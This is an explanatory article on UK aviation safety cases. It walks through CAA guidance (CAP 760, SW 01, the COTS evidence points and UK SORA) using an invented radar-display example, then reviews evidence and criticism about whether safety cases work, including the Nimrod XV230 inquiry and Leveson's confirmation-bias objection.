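| Display software draws a label in the wrong place | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
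| A fault misleads both the display and the check | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | about 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The check reduces the figures in the first four rows by a factor of 100. It does not reduce the fifth, because a corrupted message that feeds both the label and the check would cause a swap without an alert. The shares are unequal because some parts have harder tasks than others. Tracking software has trouble with crossing aircraft, whereas drawing a label next to the right symbol is easy.

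These figures become safety requirements, and the display cannot go into service until it meets all of them. The check could also introduce a new hazard. If it raises too many false alarms, controllers will learn to ignore it, and the "one in 100" figure will no longer hold. The unit therefore has to repeat steps 3 to 5, and perhaps the earlier steps, with the check in place.

### Step 7: claims, arguments and evidence

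In the last step, the unit shows that it has met each requirement. The UK Civil Aviation Authority distinguishes direct evidence, such as a test result, from backing evidence, such as proof that a qualified engineer ran the test on the right version. Software requirements must also satisfy the objectives in SW 01.

Three swaps in 3,000 hours do not show that the display meets its share. With so few events, the true rate could be as high as 2.6 × 10⁻³ per hour at 95% confidence, above the 1.6 × 10⁻³ allowed before the check. If the supplier corrects the tracking software, 1,875 hours without a swap, or about eleven weeks of continuous running, would be enough for the first four rows together. The engineers could test the check by inserting 300 artificial swaps. If the check catches them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in 100 swaps of that kind.

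Without the check, the unit would have needed 150,000 hours, or 17 years, without a swap. Adding the check makes the test feasible, but only if the layers are independent, which is the fifth row. Testing that row directly would take 750,000 hours, so the engineers have to argue it from the design. If they have overlooked a shared data feed, the other calculations will not reveal the mistake.

The CAA's suggested safety case starts by describing the system, its assumptions and its safety requirements, then gives the claims, arguments and evidence for each requirement. The next section covers limitations and shortcomings, and should include any evidence that a requirement is not met. The three swaps from the first trial would go here, with an explanation of why the corrected software makes them less relevant. The remaining sections cover monitoring and the provider's conclusion on whether the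 system is safe to use.

### One case for the whole life of a system

CAP 760 treats the safety case as a living document, which begins with the first idea for a system and ends when the provider takes it out of service. Some large organisations divide it into parts to suit their departments, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority does not require this. What the case contains depends on the stage:

| Stage | What goes into the safety case |
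|---|---|
| Concept | Main hazards, applicable rules, an outline of the argument |
| Design | More detailed hazards and risks, ways to reduce them |
| Contract | Safety requirements and the evidence that the supplier must provide |
| Building | Effects of design changes on safety |
| Entry into service | Results of site, integration and operational tests; procedures for going back to the old system |
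| Operation | Defect records, audits, checks on old assumptions |
| Removal | Effects on other systems; the provider then closes the case and files it |

Providers probably regret neglecting the contract stage most. If the unit signs before assessing the risks, the supplier may not be obliged to provide evidence that the safety case later needs. Design changes also cost more the later they come. The callsign check would have been cheaper to include in the original order than to add after a trial.

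### How far CAP 760 still counts

The CAA last amended CAP 760 in December 2010, and its catalogue still lists the document as "Current" (UK Civil Aviation Authority, 2010). CAP 760 is guidance, and a provider may assess risks in another way.

CAP 760 was already behind the law in 2010. The CAA had written it to match ESARR 4, but European regulations had since placed duties directly on providers. The amended edition therefore opens with a warning that providers must find out for themselves what the legislation requires and adapt the guidance to it. The CAA explained that it had not fully updated the guidance because the European rules were about to change again. The rules changed in 2017, and CAP 760 still refers to the older ones.

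The UK Civil Aviation Authority warns in the same foreword that the aim must be to make all accidents resulting from a change less likely, not to manage the severity and rate of a particular hazard. Assessing hazards alone may be enough for a simple one-for-one replacement of equipment, although even that can introduce new behaviour and hazards. A provider that fills in the table in the worked example one hazard at a time could miss an increase in the overall likelihood of an accident.

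A provider can complete all seven steps and still fall short of the current law, because ATS.OR.210(c) also requires a comparison of the new system with the old one, which the table does not include. Suppose the old display swapped callsigns once in a million hours. The new one could meet its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and still swap them 20 times as often. Unless something else in the change offset this, the unit would have to improve the display or argue that the loss of safety was temporary or brought other benefits.

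### Drones: from safety case to fixed objectives

Drone operators used to have a similar freedom to build their own argument. UK law puts drone flights into three categories by risk, and an operator in the middle one, the "specific" category, needs the CAA's authorisation. Until 2025, operators usually got it for non-standard flights by submitting an operating safety case, for which the CAA gave guidance in CAP 722A. The operator described its organisation, procedures and drone, identified the hazards itself, assessed the risks, and argued that its precautions were sufficient.

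In April 2025 the CAA introduced UK SORA, its version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The operator first scores the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Precautions such as a parachute can lower this score. The operator then scores the risk of meeting other aircraft. A table combines the two scores into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level).

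The level determines how thoroughly the operator must meet a fixed list of operational safety objectives in areas such as crew training, maintenance and drone design. Each objective has a required robustness, which combines how much safety a measure provides with how well the operator can prove it. A declaration may be enough at the low end of the scale, but an independent body must check the evidence at the high end.

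In CAP 760's terms, the regulators have already done much of steps 2 to 6. The operator does not have to defend its own list of hazards or divide up a failure rate, and officials can compare one application with another. This seems sensible for small companies, many of which have no safety engineers, but it also moves the risk of an incomplete list from the operator to the people who wrote the objectives. If an approach unit overlooks swapped callsigns, one safety case has a gap, whereas a hazard missing from the SORA objectives could be missing from every application that relies on them. UK SORA is an acceptable means of compliance, so an operator whose drone fits the list badly can propose another method and would then have to justify it.

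## How does the CAA want software to be argued safe?

The approach unit must argue from the design of its system, which is mostly software, that no single fault can cause errors in both the display and the callsign check. SW 01, the software section of CAP 670, sets out what such an argument must establish.

The aim of SW 01 is to reduce the risks of using software in a safety-related air traffic system to a tolerable level. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (CAP 670, 2019) requires providers to have arguments and evidence that they have achieved this. This work begins after hazard analysis, so the CAA assumes that the provider already knows what the whole system must do and how often each part may fail.

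A developer may produce the evidence by following a process standard such as IEC 61508 or DO-178B, but someone still has to argue that the results meet SW 01's objectives. The mandatory part of SW 01 is less than two pages long and is followed by about 25 pages of guidance. A provider may propose other methods if the CAA agrees.

### The five objectives

The Civil Aviation Authority starts from the idea that software should behave only in ways that are safe and that somebody has predicted. The requirements must therefore be right, the software must meet them, and nothing else in the software may interfere. Two further objectives are that the requirements stay complete as the design changes and that the evidence is about the software actually in use.

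Readers can check the list, the CAA suggests, by negating each objective and working out what would follow. For the radar display, the results might look like this (the faults are invented):

| Objective | What the provider must show | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements validity | The software safety requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for tolerable safety | The specification limits position errors but omits labels, so the software meets it perfectly and still swaps callsigns |
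| Requirements satisfaction | The software meets those requirements | The specification forbids swapped labels, but a programming mistake swaps them when two aircraft cross |
| Requirements traceability | Anyone can follow each requirement down to the level of design at which the provider shows that the software meets it | A warning for a frozen picture drops out of a later design document, so nobody programs it or tests for it |
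| Non-interference | Other software does not disturb the safety functions | A weather overlay uses so much processor time that positions arrive late |
| Configuration consistency | All the evidence relates to a known version of the software and known configuration data | The supplier tests version 3.1 with one airport's map, and the unit installs version 3.2 with another's |

Errors in the requirements are probably the hardest to catch, because a test compares the software with the specification and will pass if both have the same gap. The CAA therefore wants the provider to check the requirements using a process independent of the one that produced them.

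Traceability also works upwards, from the software to its requirements. Programmers often add functions that the requirements don't include, such as keeping the last picture on the screen when radar data arrives late. That could hide a frozen display. Under SW 01, the provider has to assess any new function that could affect safety and, if necessary, write a new safety requirement for it.

The Civil Aviation Authority describes two simple designs for non-interference. In one, each program runs to completion before the next starts and keeps no data in memory between runs. In the other, each program has its own area of memory, and the computer stops it from accessing any other area. Either design lets the provider argue that the weather overlay cannot corrupt the aircraft positions, without testing every combination of weather and traffic.

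### What a software requirement has to cover

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lists seven behavioural attributes, and each safety requirement should specify every attribute or explain why that attribute does not apply. "The display shows aircraft positions" is therefore too vague to be a safety requirement. The limits in this table are invented, but the types of evidence come from the CAA.

| Attribute | Example for the radar display | Evidence from testing | Evidence from analysis |
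|---|---|---|---|
| Functional properties | Shows each aircraft's callsign beside its position | Functional tests | Formal proof of the logic |
| Timing | Shows positions no more than two seconds late | Response times at low, normal and maximum load | Worst-case timing analysis |
| Robustness | Recovers from a power cut or a broken radar link | Deliberately injected faults | Design features that detect and handle failures |
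| Reliability | Shows a wrong label no more than a stated number of times per hour | Long runs with realistic traffic | Signs that few faults remain |
| Accuracy | Shows positions to within 200 metres | Error measured on known cases | Numerical analysis |
| Resource usage | Stays within its memory and processor limits | Worst-case load tests | Fixed allocation of resources |
| Overload tolerance | Slows down safely if traffic exceeds the design limit | Tests with excess load | Design features that limit the damage |

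Experience from earlier use can also count as evidence for any of the seven.

### Assurance evidence levels

A provider needs stronger evidence for a requirement whose failure could cause a collision than for one whose failure would only annoy controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority grades requirements by assurance evidence level, from 1 to 5. The starting level depends on the worst credible result of a failure:

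| Level | Worst credible result | Main evidence of correct function | Who assesses any analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No immediate effect on safety | Testing can be enough | No independent assessor needed |
| 2 | Significant incident | Testing can be enough | No independent assessor needed |
| 3 | Major incident | Analysis, supported by testing | No independent assessor needed |
| 4 | Serious incident | Analysis, supported by testing | An independent department |
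| 5 | Accident | Analysis, supported by testing | An independent organisation |

At level 1, a competent organisation need only state that it defined its tests according to good practice. By level 3, it must supply reports that justify the test data and verify the tools. At levels 4 and 5, the engineers must look for dangerous failures in the source code and run the tests on a configuration identical to the one in service. At level 5, they must also prove the software's timing properties.

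The provider then lowers the level if other defences would catch the failure. Monitoring the requirement takes off one level, and meeting it independently in a second channel takes off two. At least two separate forms of mitigation take off three, and many forms take off four. The CAA also gives failure rates for the defences, from 10⁻² for a reduction of one level to 10⁻⁷ for four.

A swapped callsign could end in a collision, so the labels on the approach unit's display start at level 5. Without the automatic check, one swap in 100,000 gets past the controllers, pilots and on-board alarms, so the label requirement drops by three levels to 2. The check, which misses one swap in 100, reduces the share to one in ten million and the level to 1. (This is only rough, because the CAA states the defences' failure rates per hour and the unit's figures are per swap.)

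An extra defence can greatly reduce the work needed on the software. But if the check and the display share a faulty data feed, the unit has gathered only level 1 evidence for software that needed much more. The Civil Aviation Authority also warns that a level based only on the worst outcome may be too low when a failure could cause several kinds of accident.

If a block of software has no internal barriers, every requirement in it takes the highest level that any of them needs. The label software might need only level 1, but if it shares such a block with a level 4 function, the provider has to treat it as level 4.

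The provider sets the levels, and the CAA reviews them when the system comes up for approval. The CAA considers it impractical for a regulator to agree each level during development, because design decisions keep creating and changing requirements. This late review could be expensive for a provider that sets a level too low, since it learns of the mistake only after the supplier has finished the work.

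### Direct and backing evidence

Direct evidence supports the claim itself and comes from an activity or from the software's behaviour. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is credible. In the Civil Aviation Authority's example, a provider claims that its test results apply to a known version of the source code. The direct evidence is the unique version number on every test document, assigned under a reviewed system for controlling versions. The backing evidence includes an audit of both the numbers and the reviews.

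The distinction matters a lot for experience in service. "No airport has reported a wrong label in five years" is direct evidence, but it is worth very little if the airports had no system for reporting defects, or if controllers worked around the fault without reporting it. Under SW 01's guidance, the provider should show that a reliable reporting system was running, that the records are complete, and that the software, hardware and surroundings at those airports were similar enough to its own.

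If the provider relies mainly on statistical testing or in-service experience, the CAA asks for 95% confidence. Every systematic test must pass. The provider must also point out any evidence against its claim, and if it cannot resolve the contradiction, it should not treat the requirement as satisfied.

Above level 3, the Civil Aviation Authority requires a secondary argument to support the main one, using different evidence, an independent team or both. The secondary argument need not prove the whole claim, but it must not contradict the main argument. For example, the main argument might be a mathematical analysis of the tracking software, and the secondary one a long replay of radar data. The replay cannot cover every situation, but it might expose a false assumption in the analysis.

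### When a change needs no software argument

Providers change equipment constantly, and most changes do not deserve all this. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Reasoning that SW 01 does not apply to a Change* (2009) sets out five cases in which a provider can argue that it has nothing to show under SW 01:

- the changed equipment contains no software;
- the change stays within limits that an earlier safety case already covers;
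- the hardware changes without affecting any software;
- the hardware changes without affecting safety-related software;
- the software changes without affecting safety-related software.

Each case needs its own argument and evidence. To claim that a box contains no software, the provider should preferably have a competent person inspect it or review its design. Failing that, the provider can use a formal statement from a reputable supplier.

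Unchanged software can behave differently on new hardware. A faster processor, for instance, changes how long every program takes to run, so two programs that used to finish in a safe order may no longer do so. The Civil Aviation Authority therefore asks for a list of the components that a hardware change affects indirectly, as well as those that engineers replace.

The CAA counts any data that a system needs for safe operation as software. Changing a map or a table of limits can therefore make SW 01 apply, even if the program itself is unchanged.

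### Five steps for standard equipment

SW 01 makes most sense for a developer who writes the software, keeps the design documents and can give them to the provider. An airport that buys a modem usually has only the modem and a manual. For such commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) equipment, the CAA published separate guidance, which reached its third issue in March 2010. It has five steps:

1. Set valid safety requirements for the equipment.
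2. Argue that the equipment meets the conditions for using the guidance.
3. Argue that it meets SW 01's objectives, using the CAA's templates.
4. Supply the evidence that the templates call for.
5. Claim compliance with the guidance, and explain any permitted changes to the templates.

The conditions in step 2 exclude software, such as an operating system, that comes without the hardware it runs on. The equipment must have an adequate specification, and the provider must plan how to monitor it in service. No safety requirement may be stricter than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, since the CAA does not consider evidence for a lower failure rate credible.

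The provider must also have set its requirements at a "broadly acceptable" level of risk, the lowest class in its scheme. Testers must be able to trigger the required behaviour through the equipment's inputs and observe it at the outputs.

The CAA acknowledges that the arguments in the guidance do not really hold for complex equipment such as voice switches and radar data processors, but it still lets providers use those arguments there during the scheme's first stage.

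### Why nobody can test for "corruption"

As a bad example, the CAA gives a requirement of the kind providers used to write: the probability of corruption of radar data due to the radar data processor shall be no greater than 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The radar data processor turns radar signals into the positions and labels that controllers see. Despite the precise-looking number, a tester would not know what to count as corruption. A position could be wrong or late, a callsign could belong to another aircraft, or an altitude could be missing a digit.

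These faults also differ in how dangerous they are and how easily people catch them. A controller might spot an impossible altitude at once but miss a plausible wrong callsign for several minutes. A single rate would be too strict for some faults and too lenient for others. Dividing the figure equally among them would not help, because it is based on average or worst-case assumptions about the consequences. The provider therefore has to analyse each fault separately.

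The CAA's replacement for the position part is:

- the probability that a position is wrong by more than 2 but less than 10 nautical miles shall be no greater than 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Late positions get a requirement of their own:

- the probability that a position update is more than two seconds late shall be no greater than 4.0 × 10⁻³ per hour.

Replacing "corrupted" with "inaccurate" would not have been enough, since every radar position is wrong by some amount. There is an upper limit of 10 miles because very large errors may not be believable. Small errors are unlikely to lead to an accident. The errors in between are the most dangerous, so the provider can allow small and very large ones at higher rates.

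An engineer can now test the processor by feeding it recorded radar data from aircraft whose true positions she knows and counting an event whenever the output is between 2 and 10 miles from the true position. The CAA offers these figures only as an illustration, but they are useful for trying out the rest of the guidance.

### The argument templates

The CAA provides ready-made arguments in Claims-Argument-Evidence form, one set for requirements no stricter than 10⁻⁴ per hour and another for those no stricter than 10⁻⁵. The provider copies the text, inserts references to its own evidence and adapts the argument to fit. It can use Goal Structuring Notation or plain prose instead, as long as the argument is equivalent.

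At 10⁻⁴, the provider treats the equipment as a black box and argues only for requirements satisfaction. The CAA's reasons for dropping the other four objectives are that:

- the system safety case has already established that the requirements are valid;
- nobody needs to trace the requirements into software that nobody opens;
- the provider tests the same unchanged product that it installs;
- if other functions interfered with the safety functions, the tests would show it.

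The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because equipment with identical part numbers often contains different software. The CAA itself acknowledges this and requires separate evidence for each unit unless the provider can show that the units are identical.

The remaining argument has two branches, one claiming that tests from outside can provide adequate evidence and the other that the provider has obtained it. The first branch depends on a claim that the tests can exercise enough of the equipment's state space, meaning all the internal conditions its software can be in. Because software has memory, the number of these conditions can be practically infinite. For example, a display might work for a week and then fail on the 65,536th message since it was last switched on, because a counter has passed its maximum value.

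Someone testing a black box cannot know how many states it has. The CAA recognises this as a paradox and, for simple equipment, "authorises the assumption" that the prescribed period of testing covers enough states. It considers this assumption more credible for a radio than for equipment based on a general-purpose computer, and not credible for a cluster of PCs. The radar display is probably more like the PCs than the radio.

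At 10⁻⁵ the provider has to address all five objectives, although the same evidence can often support several of them. Part of the suggested argument for non-interference is that a reputable supplier has no interest in selling goods that do not meet their specification. That argument is weak because a company can fail even when failure is against its interests, as Occidental did when it lost the Piper Alpha oil platform.

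### Adding up the points

To decide how much evidence is enough, the CAA gives each kind a number of points. The provider needs 100 points for function and 100 for integrity, which here means how rarely the equipment fails to meet its specification. The 100 points for function come from testing every functional safety requirement at the factory or on site, with no credit for partial coverage. The integrity points can come from several sources:

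| Evidence | Points at 10⁻⁴ | Points at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance test | 20 | 10 |
| Site acceptance test | 20 | 10 |
| Soak test by the provider: one week / two weeks / one month | 50 / 60 / 70 | 30 / 35 / 40 |
| Use for training: one week / two weeks / one month | 20 / 30 / 40 | 10 / 15 / 20 |
| Supplier's system tests: one / two / six system-months | 50 / 55 / 60 | 30 / 35 / 40 |
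| *Most that testing can earn* | *90* | *75* |
| Same system in service elsewhere: one / five / ten system-years | 10 / 40 / 80 | 10 / 40 / 80 |
| Supplier's experience in air traffic control: 5 / 10 / over 15 years | 5 / 10 / 15 | 5 / 10 / 15 |
| Development process below / at / above the recommended level | 10 / 25 / 30 | 10 / 25 / 30 |

The full tables also have entries for older versions of the product, expert staff and protective design features. The provider must include a factory or site test, and either a soak test or the supplier's own system tests. In a soak test, the equipment runs without a restart on a realistic range of inputs and must then pass a functional test.

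The radar position requirement of 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ is less strict than 10⁻⁴, so the first column of points applies. A factory test, a site test and a one-week soak test earn

20 + 20 + 50 = 90 points,

which is the most that testing can earn. A supplier with ten years in air traffic control adds the last ten, and the processor passes.

For a requirement of 10⁻⁵, the same evidence would earn only 10 + 10 + 30 + 10 = 60. The provider could extend the soak test to a month, use the equipment for two weeks of training and choose a supplier that followed a recognised development process at the recommended level:

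10 + 10 + 40 + 15 + 25 = 100 points.

Supplier experience would then be unnecessary. If a test or a service record shows a failure that breaks the requirement, the provider cannot claim that item's points.

Some of the values are hard to justify. At 10⁻⁴, a week of soak testing (168 hours) earns 50 points, while five system-years of service without a relevant failure (43,800 hours) earns 40. The CAA may have had good reasons, since engineers watch a soak test closely and users can miss or forget faults. Even so, service experience earns the same points for a requirement ten times as strict. The CAA describes the weightings as subjective, and it based the points for each piece of evidence on good practice as of 2005.

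### How much testing a failure rate needs

The earlier examples used the rule that *T* hours without a failure support a rate of about 3/*T*. It comes from a short calculation. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−*λT*).

Suppose the true rate is exactly at the limit. For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that such equipment would get through it only 5% of the time:

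e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λT* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and *T* ≈ 3.0/*λ*.

Equipment with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to get through. The required times are:

| Requirement, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻³ (late radar position) | 750 | 31 days |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ (wrong radar position) | 5,000 | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
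| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |

One failure raises the hours required at 10⁻⁴ from 30,000 to about 47,000. If the supplier corrects the fault, then strictly speaking the engineers have to start again, because the earlier hours were run on different software.

Ten identical units running for 3,000 hours each can substitute for one unit running for 30,000 hours, but only if they receive different inputs. Software given the same inputs from the same starting state will normally do the same thing, so replaying one day's traffic a hundred times adds very little evidence. The inputs also have to resemble real traffic in range and frequency. The CAA thinks providers' tests are very unlikely to cover the full range and even less likely to reproduce the frequencies.

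The calculation shows why the CAA stops relying on testing alone at 10⁻⁴, a limit for which it cites "a significant body of academic work" and Defence Standard 00-56. A supplier might just manage 30,000 hours by running a dozen units for a few months, but almost none could manage 300,000.

### Why the CAA accepts low confidence

The points scheme requires far less testing. The one-week soak test that helped the radar data processor pass can only support a failure rate of 3/168, or 0.018 per hour, which is 30 times the limit. A processor exactly at the limit would have a 90% chance of running for the week without failing, and one that failed ten times as often would have a 36% chance. The gap is wider at a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A month of soak testing and two weeks of training provide at most about 1,100 hours, less than half a per cent of the 300,000 hours needed.

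The CAA argues that the written requirement should be much stricter than the provider needs. In its example, equipment could fail once in 100 hours (10⁻²) before the risk became unacceptable. If the provider could be absolutely certain of the failure rate, it could set the requirement there. Because it cannot, it sets a stricter requirement, and the stricter the requirement, the less confidence it needs: 10⁻³ with high confidence, 10⁻⁴ with medium or 10⁻⁵ with low.

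This trade is reasonable if the margin is real. A month of soak testing cannot show that equipment meets 10⁻⁵, but it can support a rate of about 4 × 10⁻³, which is below 10⁻². A provider that specified 10⁻⁵ because it needed that rate has no margin to trade, and the points would badly mislead it.

For the radar data processor, the margin has to be at least 30. The approach unit should therefore ask whether its controllers could cope with a position error of more than two miles every 56 hours. If they could not, the 100 points are not enough, even if the guidance allows them. The supplier's reputation and the quality of its development process may make a failure less likely, but nobody knows how to convert them into hours.

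The CAA concedes that the assumed relationship between risk, failure rate and confidence "cannot be objectively confirmed". It also asks for extra vigilance when the equipment first enters service, which could partly make up for the weaker evidence. After about seven months of operation, the unit would have the 5,000 hours it lacked, provided someone was checking its positions and found none wrong. Until then, aircraft would be relying on the weaker evidence.

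The CAA meant this to be temporary. It believed that most providers' practices could not produce the evidence for full compliance with SW 01, so it planned a series of stages. Stage 1, from 2008 to 2010, would get providers used to structured arguments. Later stages would replace the subjective points with measured evidence, but the final stage had no date. In June 2019, CAP 670 still directed providers to the third issue of the guidance, from 2010.

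### SW 01 and Regulation 2017/373

In the June 2019 amendment of CAP 670, the Civil Aviation Authority kept SW 01's five objectives mandatory and presented SW 01 as a way to comply with Regulation 482/2008, the European regulation on software assurance. Meeting the objectives would satisfy one article of that regulation. To comply fully, a provider also had to make SW 01's guidance and assurance evidence levels compulsory in its own procedures.

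The June 2019 text of SW 01 does not mention Regulation 2017/373, which has since replaced the software regulation. A provider therefore cannot infer from SW 01 that meeting the five objectives satisfies current law, and should check the current edition of CAP 670 before treating SW 01 as mandatory.

The objectives still fit the new regulation fairly well. ATS.OR.205 does not specify what the software part of a safety argument should contain. A provider already has much of that part if it can show that its requirements are valid, that the software meets them and that the evidence comes from the right version. It must also compare the new system's safety with the old one's, which SW 01 did not require.

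## Is there evidence that safety cases work?

The CAA's templates and points are only useful if writing a safety argument makes a system safer, or at least reveals that it is unsafe. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing accident rates at similar operators with and without safety cases. Serious accidents are too rare for a small comparison to detect a difference, and regulators usually require safety cases across a whole industry at once. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety engineers at the University of York, point out that hardly anyone has answered the question for other safety activities either. The existing evidence is indirect, and the most damaging part comes from an accident.

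### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, which summarises the official inquiry. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and reported in 2009.

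BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the fire risks from a hot-air duct and the refuelling equipment, which came from design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989. He also found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it handed over its part, without making this clear to the ministry.

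Haddon-Cave thought the main reason was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this have little reason to look hard for hazards, and the safety case becomes paperwork. Lord Cullen had given a similar warning in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

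Critics and supporters of safety cases both cite the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the Haddon-Cave review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a safety case drawn up "with proper skill, care and attention" would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The safety case did not create the flaws, which were much older, but it probably did give people false reassurance. Haddon-Cave's conclusion, however, is a judgement about something that never happened, and a competent hazard analysis without a safety argument might have found the fire risks too.

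He recommended replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases" rather than abolishing them. These would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Home-grown meant that the people who operate the aircraft should do the work themselves instead of hiring consultants. The new name was a reminder that such cases are "about managing risk, not assuming safety", a phrase quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The armed forces kept the old name. A second Nimrod safety case cost over £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101, so "home-grown" and "document-lite" were evidently hard to achieve.

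### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more general objection. In papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she criticises the method itself as well as bad examples of it. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. The regulator may then read the argument, adopt the writer's view of the system, and miss the same things. Leveson would prefer engineers to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

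The task engineers are given can affect whether they find a fault in the radar display. If they have to show that the display is accurate, they will replay 40 hours of radar data, compare the positions and find that they match. With the same skills and equipment, engineers who have to make the display cause a collision will probably try crossing the paths of two aircraft, and may see the callsigns swap.

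Leveson's objection counts against safety cases in particular only if other methods suffer less from confirmation bias. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft equipment under process standards don't suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both regimes, and had seen no systematic bias in how assessors dealt with safety cases. The contributor did see bias caused by weak rules, such as those in the standard IEC 61508 for software "proven in use".

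Both replies are useful, but they are personal impressions, and neither shows that the bias is absent. An assessor who shares a bias is badly placed to notice it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Other objections are weaker. Habli and colleagues take confirmation bias seriously, but they reject the complaint that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. The complaint is false as a general claim, though it does fit the experts Penny and colleagues described, who were hired late.

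### Arguing against the claim

One reply to Leveson is to put the search for bad news into the safety case. A reason to doubt an argument is called a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it without showing that it is false. For the claim that the display never swaps callsigns, the unit might record these:

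| Defeater | Kind | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Another airport reports two swaps on the same display | Rebutting | Find the cause, and withdraw the claim until the supplier fixes it |
| No aircraft crossed paths in the 40 hours of replay | Undercutting | Replay recordings with many crossings |
| The log compares positions but not labels | Undercutting | Log the labels and run the replay again |

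The author starts with some confidence in a claim, looks for defeaters, and then revises that confidence, usually by judgement rather than calculation. The author works on each defeater until it no longer seems significant, and may describe the final confidence only as "adequate". A reviewer can then see which doubts the author considered and, more usefully, which are missing.

A biased author can also pick defeaters that are easy to answer, so the method works best if somebody else looks for them. There is no settled format yet for recording the results, though *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes one.

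Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, went further in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want most steps in an argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if everything supporting it is true. The radar case fails this test because of the swapped callsigns. To make the step deductive, the unit must add and defend the side-claim that the display cannot endanger aircraft in any other way. The doubt remains, but it is now about an explicit claim that a reviewer can challenge.

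Authors also have to write counter-claims, or whole counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. They may stop when they can justify believing that no credible new information would change the decision, a standard called indefeasibility.

Assurance 2.0 directly answers Leveson by making attempts to defeat the claim part of writing the case. But it is a proposal for writing better cases, supported by reasons why it should work rather than by a trial comparing the hazards two groups found in the same system. Adelard also makes the software that engineers use to write these cases (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024), so independent trials would be especially valuable.

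### What researchers have found in real cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell and colleagues read three real safety arguments, including one for reducing the vertical spacing between aircraft over Europe, and found fallacies such as leaving out key evidence and generalising from too few examples. They used these results and a survey of fallacies in general to write a checklist for authors and reviewers.

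This is good evidence that serious organisations publish safety cases with faulty reasoning. Three cases are too few to show how common the faults are, and the faults don't show that any of the systems was unsafe, since a true claim can have a bad argument. The evidence also doesn't show whether the same faults would have been easier or harder to find in test reports with no argument.

A NASA-sponsored review by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), addressed effectiveness more directly. Over about a year, the researchers surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They grouped their findings under seven claimed benefits and, for each one, set out how it was supposed to come about and the evidence for and against it. This is probably the best overview of the debate. But interviews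 and published experience mostly record people's opinions of the method, and people who have spent years writing safety cases may judge it too favourably.

A smaller study, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts. They generally found assurance cases helpful for communicating about safety between disciplines, but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people. Better communication could plausibly reduce accidents, but the study did not measure accidents.

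### Putting a number on confidence

If a reviewer could calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, it would matter less who wrote it. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, usually by giving each piece of evidence a number and combining the numbers into a confidence value for the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined twelve of them. Some used Bayesian networks, which combine conditional probabilities, and others used Dempster–Shafer theory, which has a separate measure of ignorance.

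Inventors usually supported a technique with a single made-up example in which the answer looked plausible. Controlled experiments and comparisons with past systems were rare. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' examples and found that the techniques could then produce implausible answers.

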